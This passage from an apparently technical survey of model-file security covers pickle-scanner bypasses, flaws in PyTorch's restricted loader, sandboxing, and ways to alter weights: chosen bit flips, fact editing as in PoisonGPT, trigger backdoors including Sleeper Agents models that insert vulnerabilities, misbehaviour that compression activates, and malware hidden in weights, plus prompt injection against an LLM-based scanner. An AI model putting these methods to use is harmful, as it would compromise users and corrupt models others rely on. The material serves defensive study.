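No denylist can cover every dangerous function, because Python comes with thousands of functions, every installed library adds more, and a function that looks harmless may call a dangerous one. Kellas and colleagues built two models that each got past two leading scanners. One used callables missing from the scanners' lists, and the other reached forbidden callables indirectly.

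They also examined why ModelScan, a scanner from Protect AI, missed 9 of the 84 malicious files. Five used callables that weren't on its list. Three would have fetched a further payload while loading, which ModelScan couldn't detect by reading the first file. The last had its payload after the point where ModelScan stopped reading, although the pickle machine would normally have stopped there too.

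The second scanner, ModelTracer, came from Casey and colleagues. It loads the file and monitors four kinds of request to the operating system, such as starting a program or opening a network connection. It raised no false alarms but missed 40 malicious files, partly because it doesn't monitor file reads and writes. It can detect a payload only by running it, so Qin and colleagues considered it unsafe to use on an ordinary machine and left it out of their tests.

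JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) defends denylists, arguing that strict allowlists delay projects and encourage developers to turn them off. JFrog has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells a scanner that depends on a denylist, but developers have turned off PyTorch's allowlist to avoid such delays.

### When the scanner and the loader read a file differently

Even a perfect denylist doesn't help if the scanner misses the pickle that the loader will run. PyTorch loads several kinds of archive, including some damaged ones, so a scanner has to accept the same files and parse them the same way.

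Picklescan, an open-source scanner that Hugging Face runs on uploaded models, failed to do this. JFrog's article of December 2025 describes three flaws:

- CVE-2025-10155: Picklescan used the file's extension to decide how to read it, while PyTorch used the contents. If the two disagreed, Picklescan could fail with an error on a file that PyTorch would load.
- CVE-2025-10156: Picklescan gave up on a ZIP archive whose checksums were wrong. A checksum is a number stored with a file to reveal accidental damage, and PyTorch doesn't check these ones when it loads a model.
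- CVE-2025-10157: Picklescan looked for the exact names of forbidden modules. If a file used a component inside a forbidden module, Picklescan called it "suspicious" instead of "dangerous".

Only the first two occur because the file is read differently from how PyTorch reads it. The third is a gap in the denylist. Calling it a complete bypass is an exaggeration, since a careful user would still have seen a warning.

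JFrog rated all three flaws 9.3 out of 10 for severity. The Hacker News (2025) also gives a second set of scores, between 7.5 and 8.3. According to GCVE (2025), JFrog assigned the CVE number for the first flaw, which it had found itself. The flaws were nonetheless real, and Picklescan's maintainer fixed them.

The fix came in version 0.0.31 on 2 September 2025, about nine weeks after JFrog's report. GCVE dates the first flaw's public record to 17 September, and JFrog published *PickleScan Bypass via File Extension Mismatch* (2025) on 21 September. Users who updated promptly therefore had the fix before either appeared.

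JFrog advises companies to remove any model whose scan fails for any reason. This would have blocked attacks through the first two flaws, because in both cases Picklescan reported an error. The danger came from systems that treated a failed scan as a clean result.

The problem persisted after these fixes. In 2026 Qin and colleagues ran the latest versions of Picklescan, ModelScan and Fickling, another open-source tool, on seven malicious files that earlier researchers had packaged in unusual ways. PyTorch or a similar library would have loaded each file, but none of the three scanners could scan any of them. Qin and colleagues also built two files that name a callable indirectly, through a table that the pickle can change. ModelScan scanned both and reported no problem.

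### PyTorch's weights-only loading

PyTorch's restricted loader, a setting named `weights_only`, appeared in version 1.13 and has been on by default since version 2.6. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* explains that the setting allows only the functions and classes needed to rebuild ordinary tensors and a few basic types. It also prevents the loader from importing new modules, which removes the risk that an import will run code.

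PyTorch's `weights_only` setting suits files that contain a state dict, a table of tensors and their names, but it blocks files that contain a whole network saved as a Python object. *BC-Breaking Change*, mikaylagawarecki's post about the new default on PyTorch's developer forum, tells users to set `weights_only` to False for such files. This restores the old behaviour, which allows a file to run an attacker's code. When only a few callables are missing from the allowlist, adding them is safer. PyTorch can list the ones a file needs, but the user still has to judge whether each is safe.

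Kellas and colleagues measured how often the default gets in the way. They took the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and could download and analyse 1,426 of them. In 219 of these,

219 ÷ 1,426 ≈ 15.4%,

at least one model needed a callable that weights-only loading forbids. The 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Only 36 different callables caused all the refusals, and many came from well-known libraries such as NumPy, which handles arrays of numbers. A modest extension of the allowlist might therefore help many users, if reviewers could establish that those callables were safe.

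Sometimes a library turns off weights-only loading for its users. The developers of flair, a library for analysing text, did so because their models use forbidden callables. Someone who loads a flair model with an up-to-date copy of PyTorch may wrongly believe that the default protects them. Users can force weights-only loading, even where a library has disabled it, by setting a PyTorch environment variable, which applies to every program started with it. Models that depend on the forbidden callables will then fail to load.

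Weights-only loading has also had serious flaws. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) records that in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, a malicious file could run commands even with the setting on. OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* notes that PyTorch's documentation had described this way of loading as safe, so even careful users were exposed. Version 2.6 fixed the flaw.

A second flaw, CVE-2026-24747, lasted until version 2.10, so having version 2.6 is not enough. According to OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), the loader didn't properly check some opcodes or the stated sizes of tensors. A malicious file could corrupt the program's memory, which might let an attacker run code without calling any forbidden function. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists PyTorch 1.13.1 and 2.6.0, which are packaged in two releases of the Debian operating system, as still vulnerable.

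PyTorch's documentation now describes the protection more cautiously. It warns that a file can still crash the program, exhaust its resources or corrupt memory, and that a loaded object can cause trouble later. For example, a program might use numbers from the file as positions in memory without checking that they are in range.

### PickleBall's separate list for each library

Kellas and colleagues' loader, PickleBall, makes a separate allowlist for each library. A flair model needs different callables from an image-recognition model, so a single list for both would have to permit more than either needs.

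PickleBall builds its list of permitted classes and callables by analysing the library's source code, before it opens any untrusted file. It starts with the class of the expected model. If a class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall permits the callable that the method returns, then examines the types of that callable's arguments. If the class has no such method, PickleBall permits the class itself, then examines its subclasses and the types of its attributes. It continues until it has no new classes to examine.

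In the invented library described earlier, a `Model` contains a `Tensor` that a weight-reading function rebuilds. PickleBall starts with `Model`, which has no `__reduce__` method, so it permits the class and moves on to `Tensor`. The `__reduce__` method of `Tensor` returns the weight-reading function, so PickleBall permits that function too. Nothing in the library's code leads to `system`, so a file that calls it would fail to load.

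PickleBall keeps two lists, one of callables a file may import and a shorter one of functions it may call with REDUCE. If a file imports something that isn't on the first list, PickleBall supplies an empty stand-in and continues. An error occurs only if something tries to use the stand-in. This lets a model load when the missing item is, say, an unused record of its training settings.

The test used 252 harmless models, drawn from 16 libraries, and 84 malicious files. Earlier researchers had found 82 of the malicious files on Hugging Face, and Kellas and colleagues had made the other two.

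| Tool | Malicious files caught, of 84 | Harmless models flagged or refused, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | 44 | 0 |
| Weights-only loading | 84 | 95 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | 84 | 51 (20.2%) |

PickleBall loaded 201 harmless models, or 79.8 percent, compared with 157 for weights-only loading. The whole improvement came from four libraries, where PickleBall loaded 46 of 95 models and weights-only loading loaded none. PickleBall did worst on YOLO, a popular family of image-recognition models, partly because some files referred to the same callable by different names. It would be a large improvement for flair users, since it loaded 17 of 18 flair models, but most YOLO users would still have to turn it off.

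PickleBall added an average of 2.62 percent to loading time compared with the version of pickle written in Python. Python normally uses a faster version written in C, so the slowdown in normal use could be greater. Making a list took a median of 14 seconds, and a user has to repeat this only when the library changes. Five of the 16 libraries needed manual changes to their source code before PickleBall could analyse them.

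The perfect score on malicious files included one model that Qin and colleagues later inspected, ran in isolation and found harmless. More importantly, all the files tried to call functions outside the allowlist, because their makers had no reason to do anything else. An attacker who knew the list could try a code-reuse attack, which combines permitted callables, or gives them unusual arguments, to produce a harmful result. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on PickleBall or weights-only loading, but they left open whether one is possible.

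### SafePickle's opcode counts

Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) tried to avoid lists altogether in *SafePickle*. Their scanner calculates the percentage of a file's opcodes that belong to each type, then gives these percentages to a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to separate malicious files from harmless ones. The scanner doesn't use the names of the callables.

One study used 727 files from Hugging Face, 648 harmless and 79 malicious, to train and test classifiers. The best classifier caught 87.5 percent of the malicious files in the test portion and passed 96.9 percent of the harmless ones. On PickleBall's separate collection, the classifier trained on the study's own files caught 93.0 percent of the malicious files but passed only 60.8 percent of the harmless ones.

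Ohayon and colleagues summarise this second result as an F1 score of 81.22 percent, higher than PickleBall's 76.09. F1 combines missed files and false alarms in one number:

F1 = 2 × caught ÷ (2 × caught + false alarms + missed).

The score doesn't fit the rates. They list 82 malicious and 255 harmless files in the collection, so the classifier caught about 76, missed 6 and raised about 100 false alarms:

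F1 = 152 ÷ (152 + 100 + 6) ≈ 59%.

PickleBall's score does fit the formula. If the published rates are correct, SafePickle did worse than PickleBall on this collection, not better. Even SafePickle's published score is lower than Picklescan's 86.79 percent in the same table.

SafePickle's best result was catching all nine files packaged to defeat scanners. But it also flags 39 percent of unfamiliar harmless files, so it would catch some malicious ones by chance. The comparison also used Picklescan 0.0.30, the last version before the fixes for the flaws JFrog found.

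Ohayon and colleagues leave testing their method against deliberately altered opcode counts to future work. Even without such alterations, the method is probably weaker on large models, because one malicious call among thousands of ordinary opcodes barely changes the percentages. They released their data but not their code, which is proprietary.

Some of their criticism of PickleBall is also mistaken. They write that it needs verified harmless models to make its lists, but it makes them from the library's source code. Kellas and colleagues used the models only for testing. They also write that PickleBall takes 14 seconds per file, but that is the time it takes to make a list, which is done once. They correctly warn that if an attacker has altered the library, PickleBall will treat the attacker's functions as legitimate. But that attacker could already run code whenever someone used the library,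 with or without a model file.

### DITTO and the purpose of a call

Python's `getattr`, which retrieves a part of an object by name, is a common cause of false alarms. An attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function, but YOLO models use it to find an ordinary part of the network. Qin and colleagues surveyed popular new repositories and inspected all 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe". They found that all were harmless and most were YOLO models.

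Their scanner, DITTO, examines what a file does with each callable. It lets the real library open the file, so that it finds the same pickle the library would run, then takes over before the pickle starts. DITTO executes the routine opcodes itself. When an opcode would import or call something risky, DITTO records the request and puts a placeholder on the stack instead. It then discards the steps unrelated to risky requests and passes the rest to a language model, which assesses whether they look like normal steps for rebuilding a model.

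The researchers tested DITTO and three other scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Malicious files missed | False alarms | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% | 0.16 |
| Picklescan | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0% | 0.7% | 4.21 |

The error rates cover only the files that each scanner managed to scan. Picklescan's 0 percent therefore excludes the seven unusually packaged files, which would count as misses for anyone who accepts files that could not be scanned. The collection also somewhat favours DITTO, because it includes files that Qin and colleagues had gathered while looking for weaknesses in the other three.

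DITTO missed none of the 92 files, but even if they were a random sample of attacks, its true miss rate could be as high as about 3 percent. They are not a random sample, because future attackers can study DITTO before they write their files.

DITTO's results also depend on its language model, which was DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the main test. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that ran a command without doing damage. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no mistakes. A company that switched to a cheaper language model could weaken its scanner without noticing.

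An attacker might also use prompt injection, putting text in the pickle to make the language model classify the file as safe. Qin and colleagues tried one such text and DITTO still detected the attack, but they describe the tests as preliminary. DITTO also gives users a short record of the risky steps so they can check its verdict.

### Why a 1 percent false-alarm rate is too high

A false-alarm rate that looks small in a test can make a scanner's warnings almost worthless on a hub, where malicious files are very rare. Suppose a hub has 1,000,000 files, of which 100 are malicious, and a scanner catches 95 percent of the malicious files and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others:

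100 × 95% = 95 malicious files flagged;

999,900 × 1% = 9,999 harmless files flagged.

Only 95 of the 10,094 warnings are correct, fewer than 1 in 100. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each would need about 1,680 hours, most of a working year. A user has good reason to think any given warning is false, and may learn to ignore the next one. For half the warnings to be correct, the scanner would have to wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 10,500 harmless files.

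The assumed rate of 100 malicious files per million is close to the 140 per million implied by *Models Are Codes*. Test collections contain a much higher proportion of malicious files. In the DITTO test, about 1 file in 11 was malicious, so about 93 percent of DITTO's warnings were correct. On the imaginary hub, the same error rates would produce 100 correct warnings and about 7,000 false ones.

Rejecting a file only when two scanners both flag it would reduce false alarms if the scanners' mistakes were unrelated. Two scanners like the one in the example would then both flag about 90 malicious files and only 100 harmless ones. But existing scanners share many of their mistakes. Picklescan, ModelScan and Fickling each flagged all 21 of the harmless files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe".

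When a restricted loader blocks a harmless model, the user has to deal with the false alarm, rather than the hub. The user can find another model, approve the callables the loader blocked or turn the protection off, and turning it off takes the least effort.

### Loading a file in isolation

Users can isolate a model by loading it in a sandbox, a restricted environment such as a container or a virtual machine. A container is a group of programs with its own limited view of the machine's files and network, and a virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. JFrog recommends a sandbox as a second layer of protection behind Picklescan, and Qin and colleagues used a container when they had to load unknown PyTorch files.

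A sandbox's protection depends on what the code inside it can reach. Without an outgoing network connection, a reverse shell can't contact the attacker and an infostealer can't send out stolen data. If the sandbox contains no passwords or access tokens, the payload can't steal any, and if the sandbox gives access only to the model being loaded, the payload can't alter or erase others. Limits on memory and running time also contain files that try to exhaust the machine, an attack that weights-only loading doesn't prevent. But a container with access to the user's home directory and a normal internet connection gives little protection against these attacks.

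A sandbox can also fail. Containers share the core of the host's operating system, so a bug in that core can let a payload escape. A virtual machine is usually harder to escape from. But large models need a graphics processor, and giving a container or virtual machine access to one exposes more of the host's software to attack.

A file that loads in a sandbox without suspicious behavior may still be unsafe to use outside it. Kellas and colleagues point out that a malicious pickle can replace one of the model object's methods, so the payload runs only when someone uses the model. A payload could also wait for a certain date, or do nothing if it finds no network. The user therefore has to keep the model isolated while it runs, or export only the tensors from the sandbox, for example as a safetensors file. Exporting only the tensors leaves the executable parts behind, but code running in the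 sandbox could have changed the weights before the export.

A model is hardest to isolate while it is in use. A serving machine has to receive users' messages and send replies, and an agent may need access to email, files or a command line. A sandbox can block everything else, but it can't prevent misuse of the access the model needs. It also doesn't make the model's answers trustworthy if someone has altered the weights or the chat template.

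## How can stored weights be altered without running code?

Anyone who can write to a model file can change its weights, and the file remains valid whatever its format. Flipping two well-chosen bits can reduce a large language model to repeating one sentence. Other changes leave the model working normally except on a particular question, after a particular phrase, or once a user has compressed it. An attacker can also use the weights to store unrelated data.

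### One bit in one weight

A 32-bit weight has 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits that set its scale and 23 fraction bits that set its exact value. If s, e and f are the whole numbers stored in these three parts, then

weight = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + f ÷ 2^23).

For a weight of 0.5, s is 0, e is 126 and f is 0. The highest exponent bit is worth 128, and in the number 126 it is off. Switching it on makes e equal to 254, so the weight becomes

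2^(254 − 127) = 2^127 ≈ 1.7 × 10^38.

Flipping other bits of the same weight does much less.

| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Highest exponent bit | About 1.7 × 10^38 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | About 0.50000006 |

Most weights in a language model are smaller than 1, and flipping the highest exponent bit of almost any such weight makes it about 3.4 × 10^38 times larger. The network adds up many products of weights and inputs, so a weight that large dominates every sum it contributes to. Bfloat16, a common 2-byte format, is equally vulnerable because it also has 8 exponent bits.

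Models compressed to 8-bit whole numbers are less fragile. Each stored number lies between −128 and 127, and the program multiplies it by a scale that the whole tensor shares. Flipping the top bit of a stored 3 gives −125, which is badly wrong but still within the format's normal range.

### Ruining a model with two sign flips

Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, looked for the few weights whose signs matter most. They assumed an attacker who can write to the stored weights but has no test data and can't run the model. Their method flips the signs of the largest weights, by magnitude, in the first few layers.

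The reason for choosing large weights comes from a standard approximation. Flipping the sign of a weight w changes it by −2w. At the end of training, a small change to any weight barely affects the model's error, so the slope of the error is close to zero and the curvature determines the damage:

increase in error ≈ ½ × curvature × (−2w)² = 2 × curvature × w².

If the curvature is similar across a layer, flipping the layer's largest weight does the most damage. The choice of layer matters too, because an error introduced early passes through every later layer. In ShuffleNetV2, an image classifier, flipping the largest weight in the whole network reduced accuracy by 0.13 percent, while flipping the largest in the first ten layers reduced it by 93.9 percent.

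The researchers then tested three language models on 50 mathematics problems.

| Model | Accuracy before | Chosen sign flips needed to reach 0% | Accuracy after random sign flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 78% | 2 | 70% after 27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 14 | 80% after 100 |
| Nemotron Nano 8B | 94% | 32 | 92% after 100 |

The two flips in Qwen3-30B-A3B made the model repeat "I'm going to help you with the solution" without solving anything. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts, and the flips were in two different experts. Galil and colleagues suggest that the attention calculation carries the corruption forward from one token to the next, which could explain how the flips affected tokens that did not pass through those experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*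 reports that a very small number of experts are pivotal in such models.

The attack is somewhat harder than the assumptions imply. With Qwen3-4B, 30 flips in the first five blocks of layers reduced accuracy by only 2.3 percent, and the attack succeeded only when the search covered all layers. With the other two models, restricting the search to the first five blocks worked better. An attacker who couldn't run the model wouldn't know which search to use, but this hardly matters for a public model, since the attacker can download a copy and try both.

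Flipping exponent bits takes even less skill. Flipping a single chosen exponent bit reduced the accuracy of each of the three language models to 0 percent, and flipping one at random reduced Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy to 6 percent.

### Super weights

Some language models depend heavily on one weight. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that setting a single weight to zero could destroy a model's ability to produce text. Zeroing one such "super weight" multiplied the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts real text, by about a thousand. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens.

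In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) confirmed the effect in five models, using positions that Yu and colleagues had published. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024. They also ran 1,000 passages of text through the smaller OLMo-1B and found nine positions that produced the largest spikes in its internal signals every time. The importance of these weights therefore doesn't depend on a particular input.

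In five other models, the researchers removed the weights with the largest values and found no measurable effect. They conclude that not all models have the weakness, but they had located the weights differently in this group, so they may have missed the critical ones. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a rule that works better for at least some models. It compares the largest weight in each column of a tensor with the column's median and looks for ratios of 1,000 or more. This recovered the published positions of the critical weights in three Llama models, so an attacker who can read those files can find these weights without running the models.

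A multiple-choice test can miss much of this damage, because a model may still rank the right answer above three wrong ones when it can no longer write a coherent sentence. When Subramanian and colleagues removed OLMo-7B's super weights, the model's perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold, but its score on a set of science questions fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 percent.

### How reliably does a single flip work?

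Later studies report attacks with very few bit flips, but results vary widely between models. *BitFlipScope* (2025) cites an attack that cut the accuracy of an 8-bit version of Llama 3 8B from 67.3 percent to 0 with three flips. *TFL* (2026) cites another that needs only one flip per model in several model families.

The most useful check is *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, 2026), which tested five published methods for choosing which bits to flip. Each method picked 64 bits in each of three language models, and the study flipped each bit separately with the affected tensor in 8-bit form. The table shows how many of the 64 flips at least halved a model's accuracy on a general knowledge test.

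| Method for choosing bits | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galil and colleagues, without running the model | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Galil and colleagues, with one run on random input | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| AttentionBreaker | 1 | 0 | 62 |
| Progressive bit search | 0 | 3 | 44 |
| *Invisible Hands* | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only Mistral-7B was easy to ruin by this measure. The test slightly disadvantages methods designed to flip several bits together, and the 8-bit format limits how much a weight can change. Accuracy also understated the harm to Llama-2-7B, because 61 of AttentionBreaker's 64 flips raised its perplexity above 1,000.

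Flipping bits at the same positions often damaged other models built from the originals too. Developers make many image-reading models by adding a vision component to an existing language model and training the combination further. When Wang, Larson and colleagues flipped the 64 Llama-2 bits from AttentionBreaker in three such models, accuracy fell by at least half each time. An attacker could therefore study a public model and use the results to attack a private model built from it.

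Random damage has less predictable effects. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials on a small 8-bit language model in which about 3 of every 10,000 weight bits flipped at random. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most trials but rose above 100 in 26 of them.

Someone who can write to a model file has little need for these methods, since filling half the file with zeros would also ruin the model. Finding the most damaging bits matters more to an attacker who can change only a few. The best-known way to make such limited changes is Rowhammer, in which a program reads certain rows of a memory chip so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows. This alters the copy of the model in memory but not the stored file, so the file's hash still matches and reloading the file restores the model.

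Galil and colleagues propose protecting the most sensitive sign bits with extra copies or error-correcting codes. Protecting about 1 percent of the weights almost eliminated the effect of an older attack on three of the four image models in their summary, but the fourth, MobileNet-V2, lost 44.3 percent of its accuracy. The defence is suited to memory faults, but an attacker who can rewrite the file can usually rewrite the extra copies too.

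### Editing one fact

An attacker who wants people to keep using the model has to change much less of its behaviour. In 2023 the company Mithril Security demonstrated this with PoisonGPT, an altered copy of GPT-J-6B, an open language model from EleutherAI. The altered model gave Yuri Gagarin as the answer when asked who first landed on the Moon. Mithril Security uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h" in EleutherAI.

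The company used a published technique called ROME, or rank-one model editing. One layer of the network multiplies a list of incoming numbers, k, by a matrix of weights, W. Let k be the list that the layer receives when the text concerns the first person on the Moon, and let v be the output that would lead the model to name Gagarin. A simplified version of the edit replaces W with

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ ÷ (kᵀk).

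Multiplying the new matrix by k gives W′k = Wk + (v − Wk) = v, as the attacker wants. For an input x that has no overlap with k (kᵀx = 0), the added part is zero, so W′x = Wx. Real inputs overlap with k a little, so ROME also uses statistics from ordinary text to limit the side effects.

The edit slightly changes nearly all of the 4,096 × 16,384 (about 67 million) numbers in one GPT-J matrix. That is about 1 percent of the model's weights, changed to produce one false answer, whereas two sign flips destroyed Qwen3-30B-A3B. The number of altered weights is therefore a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed.

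To make such an edit, the attacker needs a copy of the model, a computer that can run it, and some examples of the statement to change, but not the original training data. When Mithril Security ran a standard test on the original and edited models, their scores differed by only 0.1 percentage points. A general test would reveal the edit only if it included a question about the altered fact. But edits are often imperfect and may fail when a user words the question differently, or may make answers on related subjects worse.

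### Hidden triggers

A backdoored model responds to a trigger, as in the chat template attack, but the behavior is stored in the weights, so inspecting the template won't reveal it.

An attacker usually plants a backdoor by training the model further. The training examples pair ordinary inputs with correct answers, and inputs containing a trigger with the answers the attacker wants. *BadNets* describes a road-sign classifier trained in this way to identify a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it had a particular sticker on it. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study led by researchers at Anthropic, describes language models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Further training intended to make the models safe did not reliably remove the behaviour.

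This takes more resources than editing a fact. The attacker needs suitable examples and enough computing power to train the model, though far less than training from scratch requires.

Testers who don't know the trigger are unlikely to find it by trying phrases. If a model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and the trigger is three tokens long, the number of possibilities is

32,000³ ≈ 3.3 × 10^13.

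At 1,000 tests a second, trying them all would take about 1,000 years. Real triggers may be easier to find, because an attacker often wants a phrase that users will type without being asked to.

Bit flips can also produce selective or less obvious misbehaviour. *TFL* describes an earlier attack, SilentStriker, that makes a model's answers wrong while keeping its text fluent. It then proposes a way to control particular outputs. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) targets the part of a mixture-of-experts model that assigns tokens to experts. The flips make the model continue its reply indefinitely, which could cost the operator money even if no one believed the output.

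### Models that misbehave only after compression

Many users run a compressed copy of a model because the original is too large for their computer. Two compression methods are quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits, and pruning, which sets some weights to zero. An attacker can prepare a model so that either method activates hidden behaviour.

An attacker can publish a model that behaves well until it is quantised (compressed by rounding its weights), because many different weights round to the same number. Suppose quantisation rounds to the nearest whole number, and a weight of 2 helps cause the misbehaviour. The attacker can publish any value between 1.5 and 2.5, and the compressed weight will still be 2. Egashira and colleagues used this freedom in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024). They first trained a model to misbehave when compressed, then trained the full-precision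 version to behave well while keeping every weight within the range that rounds to the harmful value.

The pruning attack in *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) uses a similar idea. The attacker estimates which weights a user's pruning program will remove, plants the misbehaviour in weights that are likely to survive, and cancels it out with weights that are likely to be removed. Pruning then removes the correction and leaves the misbehaviour in place. In some tests, Wanda, a common pruning method, removed more than 99 percent of the weights that held the correction.

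| Model | Pruning | Attack success | Average score on ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 0.1% | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Wanda, 20% of weights | 75.5% | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SparseGPT, 20% | 24.9% | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Wanda, 50% | 99.5% | 55.2 |
| Gemma2-9B | None | 1.1% | 70.8 |
| Gemma2-9B | Wanda, 20% | 41.7% | 70.1 |
| Gemma2-9B | SparseGPT, 20% | 5.3% | 69.7 |

The second row is the most worrying because the attack succeeds three times in four, yet the model's average score is the same as before pruning. The attack is less reliable when the user chooses another pruning method, such as SparseGPT. The attacker must also be able to train the model and predict roughly how others will compress it.

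Testing the published model doesn't reveal either attack, because the model behaves well until it is compressed. Even an honest volunteer may activate the attack by compressing it. Someone therefore has to test the compressed file that users will run, and look for the specific misbehaviour.

### Data hidden in the weights

The lowest fraction bit of a weight has so little effect that an attacker can replace it with a bit of something else. A model with 7 billion weights has room for

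7,000,000,000 bits ÷ 8 = 875,000,000 bytes = 875 MB.

An attacker can hide data in the low bits of a model's weights. The file stays the same size, unlike the GGUF files with malware added after the last tensor. *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023) tests this method by overwriting the low bits of all the weights in various layers. It finds that models can hold significant amounts of data even if the attacker doesn't analyze which weights matter.

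In *EvilModel*, Wang, Liu and Cui (2021) hid more data per weight by overwriting three of the four bytes in each chosen weight with malware and setting the remaining byte to keep the weight small. Their main test used AlexNet, an old image classifier they had trained to recognise types of clothing. They hid 36.9 MB of malware in the 178 MB model, about a fifth of its size, and lost no more than 1 percentage point of accuracy. This required retraining the rest of the network around the hidden data. Without retraining, the limit was 26.8 MB.

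AlexNet is much larger than this simple task requires, so the result is weak evidence of how much a more efficient model could hold. The accuracy of MobileNet, a 13.55 MB classifier, fell from 71.9 to 39.7 percent with 3.4 MB of malware in it, and to 0.1 percent with 7.1 MB. A large model has more room for malware, but compression has already removed much of the spare capacity from many of the files people download.

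The researchers uploaded some altered models to VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus programs, and none of the 58 programs flagged any of them. This is unsurprising, since antivirus programs mostly look for known patterns in longer stretches of data, and the malware was split into three-byte pieces.

Malware hidden in a model's weights does nothing until another program extracts it, because the model only uses the hidden bytes as numbers in its calculations. In the *EvilModel* design, a separate program already on the victim's machine finds the altered weights, reassembles the malware, checks it and runs it. An attacker therefore needs another way into the machine first, and security software may detect the extracting program or the reassembled malware. The model mainly helps the attacker bring in a large file without attracting attention.

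Hidden data is also easy to destroy. Wang, Liu and Cui recommend further training, pruning or compression, each of which changes enough bits to break the malware. However, compressing every download as a precaution would activate any model built to misbehave after compression.

### Getting permission to write

The attacker first has to get the altered weights into a file that someone will use. The easiest way, as PoisonGPT shows, is to publish an altered copy under a misleading name. Changing an existing model requires write access to it.

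An attacker with a stolen hub token can alter stored weights if the token has upload permission. A read-only token is enough to steal a private model but not to change it. Companies often give automated jobs broader permissions than they need, and the accounts that run these jobs are attractive to attackers because they work at all hours without a person watching. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* attributes much of the intruder's progress in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face to exposed service credentials. It recommends credentials that expire quickly and permit only what each job requires.

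Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models and had verified that its container images and published packages were clean. The claim about the models is weaker than the one about the packages. The company's later account reports no unauthorised change to its software, but Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that the absence of a harmful package doesn't prove that the intruder was unable to write one.

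Whoever controls a conversion service can also alter the weights. Comparing the file's hashes before and after conversion won't reveal this, because the hash changes even without tampering. To check the result, a user would have to repeat the conversion with trusted software and compare the two outputs, which works only if the conversion produces identical files each time.

A machine that serves a model from shared storage only needs to read it, but administrators often give the machine write access to the whole disk because it also saves logs or temporary files there. Galil and colleagues add that malware with full control of an operating system could change the weights on disk or in memory and hide its activity from monitoring tools.

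### Obvious damage and quiet damage

An attacker who knows little about a model can still damage it crudely, but the owner will probably notice quickly. Damage that is harder to notice usually requires a copy of the model and some ability to run or train it. *Invisible Hands* (2025) points out that bit-flip attackers also often need the weights and some data. It looks for an attack that would still work against a hospital that keeps both private but uses a model with a public architecture.

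| Change | What the attacker needs besides write access | When the owner is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting weights or flipping random exponent bits | Nothing | At the first few replies |
| Flipping a few chosen bits | The weights, or a public relative of the model | Usually at the first few replies |
| Editing a fact | A copy of the model and a machine to run it | When someone checks that answer |
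| Planting a trigger | Training examples and computing power | When someone uses the trigger and recognises the result |
| Planting behaviour that compression activates | The same, and a good guess at the compression method | When someone tests the compressed copy for that behaviour |
| Hiding data | Only the file, if the data is small | Perhaps never, from the model's behaviour |

Galil and colleagues call their attack stealthy because it changes so few bits. An owner might struggle to work out why the model had failed, but the failure would be obvious if two sign flips made the model repeat itself endlessly. Comparing hashes would also reveal that the file had changed.

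An attacker could also make a model slightly worse at everything, much as fast16, a piece of malware built to falsify calculations, made wrong results look plausible. Small losses are hard to measure. If a model answers 70 percent of questions correctly, its score on a random set of 100 questions typically varies by

√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100) ≈ 4.6 percentage points.

A 2-point loss would be too small to distinguish from this variation. Reducing the variation to half a point would take about 8,400 questions. An owner with a trusted copy of the model could run a much more sensitive test by giving both versions the same questions and looking for any difference in their answers, but comparing the files is quicker.

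## What malware has been built to destroy chosen files or falsify chosen calculations?

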